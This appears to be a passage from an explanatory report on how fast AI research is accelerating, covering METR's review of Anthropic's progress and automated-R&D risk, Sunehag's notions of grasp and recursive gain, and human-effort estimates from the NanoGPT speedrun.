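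METR's assessment may exaggerate the overall improvement because the benchmarks cover tasks whose results are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of what it found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

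METR's finding is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining. Self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue even if compute and staff stayed the same, and training compute was still growing, though no faster than before. A doubled rate of progress also does not show that generation time has halved, because each generation could have brought a larger improvement.

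METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, compute or data. It has little confidence in this conclusion because it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

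On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's tests of publicly available models showed the abilities most relevant to AI research improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

### The work behind each improvement

Progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), an October paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes the speed of progress from the work each improvement takes. Sunehag defines a system's grasp as the performance it can reach with different amounts of work when the information it receives stays fixed. A system with little grasp may still succeed through "grind", by doing a lot of work. For example, a chess expert may understand at a glance a position that a novice has to analyze move by move.

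AI systems can also differ in how well they grasp the task of designing a better AI system. Sunehag defines a system as having a positive recursive gain if it contributes to a new version that needs less work to make the next improvement of similar size, or that makes a bigger improvement with the same resources. Sunehag reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a series of systems in which such gains continue.

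Suppose each improvement takes 1.5 times as much computation as the last, while the available computing power doubles each time. Each improvement then takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, infinitely many would take 48 months in total. The series still would not meet Sunehag's criterion, because the work per improvement keeps rising. A series could also meet the criterion without getting much faster, if every generation still needed three months for training and testing.

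METR's figures for Anthropic measure progress per year, so they do not show whether the work per improvement rose or fell. Counting only human work can also be misleading, because as AI agents take over coding and experiments, the human effort per improvement may fall while the total computation rises.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, provides a direct estimate of human work. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast, an average gain of about 4.4% per step. METR interviewed two of the most active participants and separately asked an AI model to estimate the effort. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of human work for each 1% speedup, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. If that rate applied throughout, the whole 33-fold speedup took about 5,600 hours.

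Participants spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, much as most of the work in a random search goes into rejected proposals. METR also gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version of the training code that people had already heavily optimized. AI agents have made only small contributions to the contest so far.
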